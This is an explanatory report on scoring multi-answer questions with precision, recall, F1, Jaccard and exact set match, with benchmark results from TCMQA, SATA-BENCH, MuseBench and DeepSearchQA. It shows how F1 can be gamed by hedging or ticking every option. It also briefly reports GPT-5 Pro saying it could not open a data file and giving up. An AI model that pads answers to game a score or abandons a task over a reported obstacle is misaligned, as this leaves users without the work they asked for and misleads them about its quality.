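# Precision, recall and F1 for questions with several correct answers, and their use in scoring AI systems

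## Scoring a set of answers against a set of correct answers

Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a list of answers matches a list of correct ones. Researchers use them when a question has several correct answers and a system, such as a search engine or a language model, should find them all. For example, the question "Which US states meet at Four Corners?" has four correct answers: Arizona, Colorado, New Mexico and Utah. If a system answers Arizona, Colorado and Nevada, then Nevada is wrong, and New Mexico and Utah are missing.

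Order and repeats do not matter, so the correct answers and the system's answers can each be treated as a set. The recorded correct answers for one input, {A, B, C, D}, are the *gold set*. The distinct answers the system gives, {A, B, E}, are the *proposed set*. A and B are true positives, or matches, because they are in both sets. E is a false positive because it is only in the proposed set. C and D are false negatives because they are only in the gold set.

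*Precision* is the share of the proposed set that is in the gold set, here 2/3. *Recall* is the share of the gold set that the system proposed, here 2/4 or 1/2. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 4/7, or about 0.57

A simpler form needs only counts. Write m for the number of matches, p for the size of the proposed set and g for the size of the gold set. Precision is then m/p and recall is m/g. To take a harmonic mean, one flips both numbers, averages them and flips the result back. The flipped numbers are p/m and g/m, their average is (p + g)/2m, and so

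F1 = 2m / (p + g)

which is twice the number of matches divided by the summed sizes of the two sets. In the example that is 4/(3 + 4). The count form also covers replies that the first formula cannot handle. If nothing matches, precision and recall are both 0 and the first formula divides zero by zero, while the count form gives a plain 0. An empty reply has no defined precision at all, and as long as the gold set has a member, the count form gives 0 there too.

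### Why a harmonic mean

An ordinary average of precision and recall is too easy to push up. Lecture slides from UNC, the University of North Carolina, give the standard reason with two extreme systems. One returns a single relevant document and gets perfect precision with recall near zero; the other returns the whole collection and gets the reverse. An ordinary average would give each of them about a half. The Four Corners question shows the same effect:

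| Reply | Precision | Recall | Ordinary average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, E | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| A alone | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| A, B, C, D and six wrong states | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| All fifty states | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

With an ordinary average of precision and recall, listing every state in the country scores nearly as high as the original reply, and naming Arizona alone scores higher. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so neither tactic gets a high score.

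That explains why some penalty for imbalance is useful. The computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen gave two arguments for this particular one. *Evaluation*, a chapter of the textbook *Information Retrieval* (van Rijsbergen, 1979), sets out the more direct argument for sets of documents. It measures the mismatch between two sets as the number of members that are in only one of them, divided by the sum of the sets' sizes. In the example, those members are C, D and E, so the mismatch is 3/7. This score equals 1 − F1. The other argument is about a user who would give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but would not make the same trade a second time. On a plot of precision against recall, the curves joining points that such a user finds equally good bend towards the origin, as the harmonic mean's curves do.

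Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, point out that other means, including the geometric mean, also produce curves of that shape, and they conclude that the choice of the harmonic mean looks arbitrary. The choice matters in the table, where the first and third replies tie at an F1 of 0.57 but the geometric mean would put the ten-state reply ahead, 0.63 to 0.58. *A Review of the F-Measure* also rejects the common claim that a harmonic mean is the natural way to average rates. Powers (2015) mentions this motivation in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, but regards the measure as "based on a mistake". A harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of precision and recall. In the example, these are 1.5 proposed answers per match and 2 gold answers per match, which are quantities of different kinds.

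The weights F1 gives to precision and recall also change from reply to reply, so it is only loosely true that F1 treats them as equally important. Christen and colleagues show that F1 equals an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall in which the weight on recall is g/(p + g). That weight is 4/7 for the original reply but only 4/54 for the fifty-state reply, so perfect recall adds just 0.07 to the latter's score.

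Christen and colleagues also criticize F1 for ignoring true negatives, the items that a system rightly leaves out, but this criticism has much less force for sets of answers. The gap is serious in cancer screening, where it matters to healthy people that the test clears them. In the Four Corners example, 45 states are in neither the gold set nor the reply. Counting them as successes would give the reply an accuracy of 47/50, but an empty reply would get 46/50. Christen and colleagues find F1 better justified in biological taxonomy, where it compares two specimens by the traits they share and nobody can count all the traits that both lack. A question with a set of answers is much closer to that case than to screening.

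Their advice to always report precision and recall alongside F1 is sound either way. The first and third replies in the table have the same F1, but one is short and gives only half of the correct answers, while the other gives all of them mixed with wrong ones.

Where one kind of error is worse than the other, the general form F-beta shifts the balance:

F-beta = (β² + 1) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

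A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision. The Four Corners reply has higher precision than recall, so it scores higher at β = 1/2 (0.63) than at β = 2 (0.53).

### The Jaccard index and exact set match

The *Jaccard index* divides the matches by the number of distinct answers in the two sets together, m/(p + g − m). The example has five distinct answers, A to E, and two matches, so the index is 0.4. Since p + g equals 2m/F1, substituting it into the formula gives

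J = F1 / (2 − F1)

and 4/7 divided by 10/7 is indeed 0.4. The two scores rise and fall together, so on a single question they always agree about which of two replies is better. The Jaccard index is the lower number except at 0 and 1, where they coincide. It also has a plainer reading than F1, as the share of all the answers in play on which the system and the record agree. Christen and colleagues recommend it for that reason, under the name F*.

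*Exact set match* is stricter, giving 1 if the proposed set equals the gold set and 0 otherwise. The example scores 0, as would a reply of A, B and C, even though that reply's F1 is 6/7, or 0.86. A table of results may use "exact match" for a more lenient score. For example, *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025), a study of questions with many answers, also reports "subspan exact match", which in its setting gives credit whenever the reply includes the whole gold set. Extra answers don't lower this score, so the fifty-state reply would get credit.

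### From document search to free text

The scores come from document retrieval. In 1966 the librarian Cyril Cleverdon listed six ways to measure a retrieval system, two of which, precision and recall, concerned the quality of its results. The gold set was the documents that a panel of experts had judged relevant to a request. Christen and colleagues trace F1 to van Rijsbergen's book, and the measure's wider use to MUC-4, a 1992 conference on extracting facts from text. The letter F apparently comes from someone confusing the measure with a different function in the book.

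Multi-label classification, in which one input may have several labels, uses the same arithmetic. For example, people might tag a photograph "beach", "dog" and "sunset" from a fixed list of a thousand tags, and those three tags are then the gold set. A fixed list makes scoring easy because each label has one spelling and anyone can count the labels that a system correctly left out. It also allows scores that depend on the length of the list, such as Hamming loss, which is the share of all labels on which the system and the gold set disagree. If the list is the fifty states, the Four Corners reply has a Hamming loss of 3/50.

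When a language model writes its answers freely, there is no such list of possible answers. Hamming loss can't be computed, because it divides by the number of possible answers. F1 still works because it doesn't use that number, but the scorer has to decide whether "N. Mexico" counts as C, and whether "Arizona" and "AZ" in the same reply are one answer or two. If the scorer counts them as two, the second is an extra answer and lowers precision.

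Benchmarks differ in how they match predicted answers to correct ones. *QAMPARI* (2022), an early test of questions with many answers, compares the predicted set with the gold set in the standard way. The QUEST-LOFT study ensures that every final answer is an entity's official title, so comparing character strings is enough. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 900 research tasks in 17 fields that AI agents answer by searching the open web, could not rely on string comparison. It uses an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing) to check whether each proposed item has an equivalent in the gold set. Its main ranking score is F1, and *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, also reports its DeepSearchQA results as F1.

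### Three situations that look alike

A gold set with four entries can mean quite different things, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

"Which US states meet at Four Corners?" is an *all-required question* because a full answer must include every member of the gold set. A system that replies "Arizona" has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/4 and an F1 of 0.4. The low F1 is fair because the reply leaves out three of the four states.

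"Name a US state that borders Mexico" also has four correct answers: California, Arizona, New Mexico and Texas. But it is an *any-one question*, which needs only one acceptable answer. A system that replies "Texas" fully answers the question but again gets an F1 of 0.4, so any-one questions need a different scoring rule.

The third case is one answer with *variant wordings*. "Which city is home to the headquarters of the United Nations?" has one correct answer, which a record might list as "New York", "New York City", "NYC" and "New York, N.Y." If a program treats those strings as four answers, the reply "NYC" also gets 0.4, solely because of how the answer was recorded.

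In 1968 William Cooper proposed that a query should state how much the user wants: one relevant document, some number of them, all of them or a given proportion. His score was the number of irrelevant documents the user must look through before finding enough relevant ones. Van Rijsbergen gives an example ranking of twenty documents, seven of them relevant. The same ranking scores 1 for a user who wants one relevant document and 8 for a user who wants all seven.

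Modern benchmarks often mix types of question. Epoch AI, a research group, describes a test of web-research agents in which some tasks are scored by precision, some by recall, some by F1 and some as right or wrong. DeepSearchQA includes single-answer questions as well as questions that require lists, and Gupta and colleagues state that F1 on the single-answer questions is always 1 or 0. This is true only if the system gives one answer. When the question is who won the 1994 World Cup, they count the reply "Brazil and Italy" as a failure, although the F1 formula would give it 2/3.

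The name F1 is also used for other calculations, especially in work on questions with one answer. *A Dataset for Answering Time-Sensitive Questions* (2021) splits each answer into words, computes F1 over the words and keeps the highest score among the accepted strings. If "New York City" were the only accepted string, the reply "New York" would have a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. This F1 measures shared words within a single answer. *Dataset and Neural Recurrent Sequence Labeling Model for Open-Domain Factoid Question Answering* (2016) counts whole questions instead. Its precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and its recall is the share of all questions that the system answered correctly. Low recall with high precision then means that the system often declined to answer. In the rest of this report, F1 compares a proposed set of answers with a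 gold set.

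## Averaging over many questions, and comparison with exact match

A benchmark usually has hundreds or thousands of questions, and researchers want one score for each system. They can combine the per-question counts in several ways, and the resulting scores can differ widely.

Suppose a test has two questions. Question 1 has one correct answer, and the system gives only that answer. Question 2 has twenty correct answers, and the system gives five of them and no others. Precision is 1 on both questions. Recall is 1 on Question 1 but only 1/4 on Question 2, so the F1 scores are 1 and 0.40.

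The *mean of F1* is the average of those two scores, 0.70. *Pooled F1*, or micro F1, is calculated from the total counts, as if the whole test were one question. The system has 6 matches from 6 proposed answers, and the two gold sets have a total of 21 members, so pooled F1 is 12/27, or 0.44. The *F1 of the means* is the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall. Mean precision is 1 and mean recall is 0.625, which gives 0.77.

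### Which questions count most

The mean of F1 gives every question the same weight, while pooled F1 gives more weight to questions with long lists. Pooled F1 is a weighted average of the per-question scores in which each question's weight is p + g, the total size of its two sets. Question 1 has a weight of 2 and Question 2 a weight of 25, which is 93% of the total. The weight also grows with the length of the system's reply. In a test of a thousand questions, one reply with 5,000 wrong answers can lower the mean of F1 by at most 0.001, but it can lower pooled F1 drastically.

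The F1 of the means gives more weight to Question 1. A weighted average of the two F1 scores, 1 and 0.40, would need about 62% of its weight on Question 1 to reach 0.77. The harmonic mean is supposed to penalise the low recall on Question 2, but averaging has already combined that recall of 0.25 with Question 1's to give 0.625.

Two more systems show that the choice can change the ranking. System A is the one above.

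| System | Reply to Question 1 | Reply to Question 2 | Mean of F1 | Pooled F1 | F1 of the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The correct answer | 5 correct | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| B | One wrong answer | All 20 correct | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| C | The correct answer and 3 wrong | 5 correct | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

A beats B on the mean of F1 but loses by a wide margin on pooled F1. The order of B and C also depends on whether one averages before or after taking the harmonic mean. C has an F1 of 0.40 on both questions, yet its F1 of the means is 0.63, because its perfect recall on Question 1 raises its mean recall and its perfect precision on Question 2 raises its mean precision.

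Gaps of this size also occur in real results. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, Forman and Scholz tested a text classifier on four batches of documents. For the same predictions, the pooled F1 was 58%, the mean of F1 was 69% and the F1 of the means was 73%.

The mean of F1 seems the best default for questions people actually ask, because each person cares about the reply to their own question. *Evaluating Extreme Hierarchical Multi-label Classification* (Amigó and Delgado, 2022) gives a medical argument for the same preference: finding one symptom in each of 1,000 patients does more good than finding 1,000 symptoms in one patient. Pooled F1 makes more sense when every answer a system gives becomes a database entry, since errors per entry are then what matters.

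The three averages are equal if all the gold sets are the same size and all the replies are the same length, and they stay close if the lengths vary only a little. *FailureSensorIQ* (2025), a test on sensors and equipment failures, includes a set of questions with exactly two correct options each. OpenAI's o3 model selects an average of 2.4 options per question in this set, and its micro and macro F1 are both 0.645.

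### Two formulas with one name

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that some papers use "macro F1" for the mean of F1 and others for the F1 of mean precision and mean recall. They proved that the F1 of the means is never lower than the mean of F1, and that the gap can come arbitrarily close to 0.5. They averaged over classes rather than questions, but the algebra is the same for any list of precision and recall values.

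Their extreme case is a classifier with two classes. It has perfect recall and a precision of about 0.01 on one class, and perfect precision and a recall of about 0.01 on the other. F1 is about 0.02 for each class, so the mean F1 is also about 0.02, but the F1 computed from mean precision and mean recall is 0.505. A question-answering system would get nearly the same numbers from two replies that are close to useless, one giving a single correct answer to a question that has a hundred, and the other giving a hundred answers to a question that has only one.

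Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of F1, and ask researchers at least to state which formula they used. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites papers as late as 2022 that use the F1 of the means. It acknowledges that this version, which takes the harmonic mean last, fits the name F1 slightly better. But the F1 of the means doesn't split into contributions from each class or question, which makes it harder to trace a low score to its cause.

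Other uses of "macro" add to the confusion. In scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.f1_score*, a widely used Python function, "macro" means an average over labels, and the average over questions is called "samples". El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, average over types of question. Their 19,137 questions cover 50 relations, such as which awards a person has won, and they worried that easy relations would inflate a pooled score.

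The numbers in a published table are sometimes enough to rule out a formula. In the document-search results of BioASQ's *Task 7b*, a contest in biomedical question answering, one system has a mean precision of 0.2100, a mean recall of 0.2357 and an F-measure of 0.1845. A harmonic mean always lies between the two numbers that go into it, and this F-measure is below both, so it can't be the F1 of the means, which would be 0.222. It is safer to print both the F1 of the means and the mean of the per-question F1 scores, as *evaluation.py* does. This is the official scoring script for a line of research on answering questions from Freebase, a database of facts.

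### Why averaging by label rarely suits free text

The per-label average comes from multi-label classification. For photo tags, one computes the F1 for each tag, such as "beach" or "dog", over all the photos, then averages these scores. This is informative when the list of tags is fixed and each tag occurs many times, because a system that does well only on common tags gets a low score.

Amigó and Delgado point out that scores can still change substantially with the choice of classes, because test items are supposed to be a random sample but classes are not. If the list of classes had fifty dog breeds in place of "dog", dogs would count fifty times as much.

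The ranking of systems can also change a great deal. Nowak, Lukashevich and colleagues (2010), in *Performance Measures for Multilabel Evaluation*, studied a photo-tagging contest with 53 tags and 73 entries. One entry ranked 53rd on a per-tag measure and 10th on a per-photo measure, although the two measures also differ in how they count errors.

Free-text answers raise a more basic problem, because most of them are correct for only one question in the test. Each "label" then occurs once, and its F1 can only be 1 or 0. Suppose that none of the states in the Four Corners example appears in any other question. Arizona and Colorado then score 1, while New Mexico, Utah and Nevada score 0, and the average is 2/5, which is the Jaccard index. Over a whole test of such questions, the per-label average equals the Jaccard index of the pooled counts. If the researcher averages only over labels that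 occur in a gold set, the average becomes pooled recall, 2/4 in the example, and the wrong answer Nevada does not lower it.

Even a fixed list can cause trouble if it is long. *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (Burchell, Birch and colleagues, 2024) tested three programs that name the languages in a sentence. Two of them chose from 201 languages, while a typical test set of mixed-language sentences contained only two languages. The programs often named languages that never occurred in the test set, which left precision and recall undefined for those languages. Burchell and colleagues switched to exact match, Hamming loss and the false positive rate.

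### Empty replies and empty gold sets

A system may return nothing because it declines to answer or because its reply is unreadable. F1 is then 0 if the gold set is not empty, but precision is undefined, so anyone who reports mean precision needs a rule for these cases. By default, scikit-learn sets undefined scores to 0, but users can set them to 1 or leave them out of the average.

*evaluation.py* gives an empty reply a precision of 1, a recall of 0 and an F1 of 0. The precision of 1 has no effect on the mean of F1, but it raises the F1 of the means. Suppose a system answers half the questions perfectly and returns nothing for the rest. Its mean of F1 is 0.50, and its F1 of the means is 0.67. The F1 of the means would be 0.50 if empty replies got a precision of 0.

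Leaving out empty replies distorts the average most. Suppose one system answers all 100 questions on a test with a mean F1 of 0.60, while another answers only the 20 easiest, averages 0.90 on those and declines the other 80. If the scorer leaves out empty replies, the second system scores higher, with 0.90 against 0.60. If empty replies count as 0, it scores 0.18. Forman and Scholz saw the same effect on real data when their classifier found nothing in one of four batches. Counting that batch as 0 gave a mean F1 of 67%, and skipping it gave 89%. A score that leaves out empty replies can still be useful for measuring the quality of the answers given, but it has to be reported with the share of questions answered.

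Some questions, such as "Which US states border Portugal?", have no correct answers, so the gold set is empty and a system that replies "none" is right. All the counts are then 0, and even the count form gives 0/0. Amigó and Delgado report that the usual convention is to give full marks, which is sensible because the system's set and the gold set are equal. The scikit-learn default of 0 would treat a correct reply as a failure. *evaluation.py* stops with an error because it does not handle questions without answers.

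If an empty answer gets full marks when a question has no answer, and 30% of the questions have none, a system that never answers anything gets a mean F1 of 0.30. It helps to report these questions separately, as the retrieval contest TREC did for questions with a single answer. TREC's *QA track, main task results* list a system that declared 20 questions unanswerable but identified only one of the 16 that had no answer.

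### What exact set match hides

Exact set match avoids most of these choices because its average is the share of questions that the system got completely right. However, it does not distinguish near misses from complete failures. If the gold set is {A, B, C}, the replies {A, B}, {A, B, C, D} and {E} all score 0, although their F1 scores are 0.80, 0.86 and 0.

"Select all that apply" tests are a good place to compare the two scores, because the options are listed and nobody has to judge wording. For *TCMQA*, Huang, Lin and Lin (2026) collected 38,279 questions from licensing exams in traditional Chinese medicine. Each has five options, and 2,386 have more than one correct option, averaging 3.5. They tested 29 fairly small open models, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. The best model, Qwen2.5-14B, got 79.51% of the single-answer questions right but only 54.99%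 of the multi-answer ones.

That fall doesn't have to mean that the model knows less about the multi-answer questions. A single-answer question has five possible replies, while a question with at least two correct options has 26. A model that judged each option separately and was right 89% of the time would get all five right on only about 55% of questions. The other scores fit this reading, since the model's precision and recall are both above 90%:

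| Model | Options named, on average | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact set match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.40 | 92.4% | 90.4% | 90.1% | 55.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3.82 | 76.3% | 83.4% | 77.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.84 | 81.3% | 42.2% | 51.4% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.90 | 69.0% | 20.2% | 30.7% | 0.0% |

Qwen3.5-2B names about half as many options as it should, and most of those are correct. Gemma-3-12B names slightly too many and makes more mistakes. Both score low on exact match, and only the other columns show that they fail in different ways. Gemma-3-270M names fewer than one option on average, so at least a tenth of its replies must be empty, and its precision depends on how empty replies are scored.

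F1 also has a weakness on this test, because it rewards selecting every option. On average, 3.5 of the five options are correct, so a letter picked at random is right 70% of the time. A program that ticked all five boxes on every question would have a mean F1 between 0.79 and 0.82, depending on how the sizes of the gold sets are spread, which is higher than Gemma-3-12B's score. Exact match would give the same program credit only on questions where all five options are correct.

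*SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader test of 1,604 questions from six fields, including law, biomedicine and news. Each question has 3 to 16 options, and the instructions say that at least two are correct. Of the 27 models tested, all from mid-2025 or earlier, o3 had the highest exact match, 41.8%, with a precision of 87.5% and a recall of 81.2%. GPT-4.1 had a slightly lower exact match but a higher Jaccard index.

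Some of the near-ties in their results are more telling than the ranking:

| | Precision | Recall | Jaccard index | Exact set match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 80.3% | 85.1% | 71.1% | 35.9% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 87.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 35.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.6% | 60.6% | 55.6% | 17.9% |
| Non-expert humans | 60.6% | 54.4% | 45.0% | 17.9% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku named slightly too many options on average and Claude 3 Opus about half an option too few, but their exact match scores are almost the same. Llama 3.1 70B tied with the non-expert humans on exact match, but about one in ten of the options it picked was wrong, compared with about four in ten for the humans. That difference matters a lot to someone who will act on every option in the reply.

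Most of the models picked too few options. To test how much this mattered, Xu and colleagues told three models the number of correct options for each question. Average exact match rose from 33.0% to 54.0%, while precision hardly changed. Part of the gain comes from the task getting easier, since the number rules out most of the possible sets, but it also suggests that many failures came from selecting the wrong number of options. Telling the models only the average number of correct options per question across the test lowered exact match from 33.0% to 27.3%.

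The two scores can also rank systems in opposite orders. *MuseBench* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models interpret clips of films, artworks, stage performances and games. Its multi-answer questions have two to four correct options out of as many as eight, and the instructions don't give the number of correct options. On the game questions, a video model called LongVU had an F1 of 67.6%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at 59.6%. On exact match, LongVU got 1.7% and Claude 18.4%, while random guessing would have got 6.4%. LongVU's recall was 91.7% because it selected far too many options.

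Exact match depends heavily on the gold set being right, because one disputed option is enough to fail a good reply. When Fan and colleagues had experts check a sample of 320 questions, agreement was 87% on the single-answer questions but only 69% on the complete sets for the multi-answer ones. Over all the multi-answer questions, human experts scored 78% on exact match and the best model scored 52%. The experts' score is a more realistic target for a model than 100%.

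## What F1 rewards: when to add another answer and when to stop

A system that lists answers has to decide when to stop. Suppose it has given the answers it is confident about and has one more candidate that may be wrong. Adding the candidate raises recall if it is correct and lowers precision if it is wrong. The count form of F1 shows how likely the candidate must be to be correct before it is worth adding.

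### The half-of-F1 rule

As before, m is the number of matches, p the size of the proposed set and g the size of the gold set, so F1 is 2m/(p + g). Let q be the chance that the candidate is correct. Adding it makes the proposed set one longer and adds q matches on average, so the expected F1 becomes

2(m + q) / (p + g + 1)

This is higher than the present F1 if (m + q)(p + g) is greater than m(p + g + 1). Cancelling the common term leaves q(p + g) > m, or

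q > m / (p + g) = F1 / 2

An extra answer raises expected F1 only if its chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. For example, if a reply has 4 matches from 5 answers and the gold set has 5 members, F1 is 0.800. Adding a guess with a 41% chance of being correct raises expected F1 to 0.802, although the guess is more likely to be wrong than right.

F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold is never above 50%. It is much lower for a poor reply. The Four Corners reply has an F1 of 0.57 and a threshold of 29%, while a reply with an F1 of 0.2 has a threshold of 10%. A weak system can therefore raise its score by adding unlikely answers that would lower a strong system's score.

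A system doesn't know its number of matches while it is writing, but it can use the expected number, which is the sum of its answers' chances of being correct. Suppose a question has exactly three correct answers and the system has six candidates, which it adds in order of probability:

| Candidate | Chance of being correct | Half of F1 before adding it | Expected F1 after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
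| 1st | 90% | 0 | 0.450 |
| 2nd | 80% | 0.225 | 0.680 |
| 3rd | 60% | 0.340 | 0.767 |
| 4th | 40% | 0.383 | 0.771 |
| 5th | 20% | 0.386 | 0.725 |
| 6th | 10% | 0.363 | 0.667 |

The best list has four answers, one more than the number of correct answers. The fifth candidate's 20% probability of being correct is below the 38.6% threshold, so the system should stop at four.

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves a related result for classifiers that score every item and accept those above a cut-off. The best cut-off is half the highest F1 that any cut-off can achieve. In the table the highest F1 is 0.771, so the best cut-off is 0.386, which accepts the first four candidates and rejects the last two. The proof uses the same comparison as above, but with a small group of items near the cut-off instead of a single answer.

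The result assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that 40% of the items with a score of 0.4 are correct. It also assumes that the developer knows how the scores of correct and incorrect items are distributed. Language models' stated confidence may not be calibrated, but *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that a cut-off can still work with any score that ranks the items in the same order as their true probabilities. The developer can then find the right cut-off by trying several on training data.

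### What the moving threshold leads to

If each kind of error carries a fixed penalty, the cut-off depends only on those penalties. With F1, it also depends on the other items in the calculation. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a 10% chance of being correct, which is worth accepting if every other item in the batch is less likely to be correct. In a large batch where every other item has a 50% chance, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the cut-off is about 1/3, so the same item should be left out.

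The threshold for adding an answer depends on how F1 is averaged. If F1 is calculated for each question and then averaged, the threshold for each question is half its F1, so a system should include answers that are less likely to be correct on questions it finds hard. If F1 is pooled, one threshold applies to the whole test.

Lipton and colleagues also prove that if a classifier can't tell the items apart at all, it maximises expected F1 by accepting everything. If a share b of the items is correct, accepting all of them gives an F1 of 2b/(1 + b), and half of that is always less than b, the chance that any one item is correct. A system can exploit this on a multiple-choice test by ticking every box. The problem also arose in their case study, which tagged biomedical articles from a list of 26,853 terms. If the classifier loses the information it needs to recognise rare terms, maximising the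 per-label average of F1 leads it to assign those terms frequently, which they call "far from desirable".

The half-of-F1 rule is exact only if the size of the gold set is known. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user means a reading of the question with ten correct answers, and a 40% chance that the user means one with a single, different answer. A system that gives only the answer to the second reading has an expected F1 of 0.40. Adding one of the ten other answers lowers this to 0.37, even though that answer has a 60% chance of being correct. If the first reading is right, one match out of ten adds little to F1, and if the second is right, the extra answer lowers F1 by a third. Adding all ten raises expected F1 to 0.64, but a system that added answers one at a time until expected F1 fell would stop after the first answer.

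### Training for precision or for recall

In the same example, if the system may give only one answer, the best choice depends on whether it is scored on precision or recall. Any of the ten answers has an expected precision of 0.60, compared with 0.40 for the answer to the second reading. But each of the ten has an expected recall of only 0.06, because it is one of ten correct answers, while the answer to the second reading has an expected recall of 0.40.

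*Multilabel reductions* (Menon, Rawat and colleagues, 2019) studies what this means for training. When there are many possible labels, developers often replace the multi-label problem with simpler ones, which is called a reduction. One common reduction trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label. Another picks one of the correct labels at random and trains the model as if that label were the only correct one. Unlike the first method, random picking gives each label in a gold set of ten only a tenth of the weight, as recall does.

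Menon and colleagues analysed five such reductions and found that each optimises either precision or recall among a fixed number of top-ranked labels. Those that divide an example's weight among its correct labels, including random picking, optimise recall, and the others optimise precision. In general, no reduction is optimal for both, because the two measures can require different rankings. The exceptions are when every input has the same number of correct labels, or when the labels are independent given the input.

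The choice of reduction also affects the half-of-F1 rule, because only one of the five, the separate yes-or-no classifiers, produces scores that estimate each label's own chance of being correct. A developer who applied the rule's cut-off to scores from the other four could stop the list too early or too late.

### Hedging when only one answer is right

F1 can reward a system for giving two answers to a question that has only one. Suppose one candidate has a 60% chance of being right and the other has a 40% chance. Naming only the likelier one gives an F1 of 1 or 0, which averages 0.60. Naming both guarantees one match, with a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so F1 is always 0.67. The average score rises even though the system is no better at identifying the right answer, and the user still has to find out which one it is.

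When a question has only one correct answer, adding the second most likely candidate raises the expected F1 if it is more than half as likely as the first. With ten equally likely candidates, naming one gives an average F1 of 0.10, and naming all ten gives 0.18.

The Jaccard index does not have this weakness. Naming both candidates scores 1/2, less than the expected 0.60 for naming only the likelier one. On a question with one correct answer, a reply's expected Jaccard index is the average probability that its answers are correct, so adding a less likely answer can't raise it. F1 and the Jaccard index always rank two replies the same way once the correct answer is known, but their expected values beforehand can rank them differently.

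### DeepSearchQA

DeepSearchQA was designed to catch both hedging and stopping too early. *Build with Gemini Deep Research* (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025) announced it in December 2025 along with a new version of Google's research agent, and the paper followed in January 2026. One of its 900 prompts asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunisation rate of at least 85%, according to World Bank data for 2023. The prompts specify a date or a fixed source so that the answers don't change over time.

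Annotators wrote the prompts and the gold sets. Three reviewers then researched the answers without seeing the gold set, and their results were compared with it. When the two differed, the team decided whether the error was in the gold set, the reviewer's answer or the prompt, and dropped ambiguous prompts. This should catch many errors, but the reviewers may all overlook the same obscure item, and a system that finds it would then lose precision.

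Besides averaging F1 over the prompts, Gupta and colleagues sort the replies into four categories:

- *Fully correct*: the reply has every gold answer and nothing else.
- *Correct with extraneous answers*: it has every gold answer and at least one wrong one.
- *Partially correct*: it has some of the gold answers but not all, with or without wrong ones.
- *Fully incorrect*: it has none of them.

The leading system, Gemini Deep Research Agent, had an F1 of 81.90, but only 66.09% of its replies were fully correct. The table shows the top four systems, with the partially correct share worked out from the other three:

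| System | Fully correct | With extraneous answers | Partially correct | Fully incorrect | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.09% | 10.30% | 13.66% | 9.95% | 81.90 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.18% | 8.12% | 12.57% | 14.13% | 78.98 |
| GPT-5 | 59.41% | 6.56% | 14.12% | 19.91% | 73.24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.56% | 9.89% | 20.77% | 12.78% | 76.86 |

The whole gap between the leader's two scores comes from replies in the two middle categories, which make up 24% of its replies and have an average F1 of about 0.66. Such replies also explain why Gemini 3 Pro Preview has a higher F1 than GPT-5 despite giving fewer fully correct replies, although the difference in fully correct replies is within the margin of error.

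The paper's examples of hedging include answering "Canberra or Sydney" for the capital of Australia and including Pluto in a list of the planets. The list of planets gets an F1 of 0.94, and the capital answer gets 0.67. In an example of stopping too early, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet of airport punctuality data, replied that it couldn't open the file and gave up. The Gemini agent found the same data, moved on to other sources and got the answer partly right.

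A system can also stop too early by listing candidates without filtering them. For one prompt, the correct answers were the botanists with papers in an Oxford library who never held a certain professorship. GPT-5 Pro found the list of botanists but did not remove those who had held the post.

### Does F1 equal exact match on single-answer prompts?

The formula alone doesn't make them equal, since "Canberra or Sydney" gets an F1 of 2/3. Gupta and colleagues could be right that they are equal only if the grading code had a special rule for single-answer prompts.

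The published grading method shows no sign of an exception for single-answer prompts. The LLM judge's instructions are to mark each expected answer as found or missing, and to list any "excessive answers" that are not in the gold set. NVIDIA's *DeepSearchQA Evaluation for AI-Q Deep Researcher*, a guide that follows the method of the official starter code, defines precision as the number of correct answers divided by correct plus excessive answers. If the judge lists Sydney as excessive, F1 is 2/3, and if it doesn't, F1 is 1. Exact match would give the reply 0 in either case. The fully correct share counts the reply as a failure only if the judge lists Sydney as excessive.

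NVIDIA also lists a points scale that rewards hedging even more than F1 does. A reply gets 100 points if it is fully correct, 75 if it has every gold answer plus any extras, and at most 50 if it is only partly correct. Suppose a question has one correct answer, and two candidates have a 60% and a 40% chance of being it. Naming the likelier one earns 60 points on average, and naming both earns 75. Because the deduction doesn't grow with the number of extras, a reply listing all fifty states would also get 75 points on the Four Corners question.

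Scoring methods also differ in how they treat empty replies. The open-source testing toolkit EvalScope leaves them out of the average F1 and reports them separately, according to its *DeepSearchQA* guide.

### More recent scores

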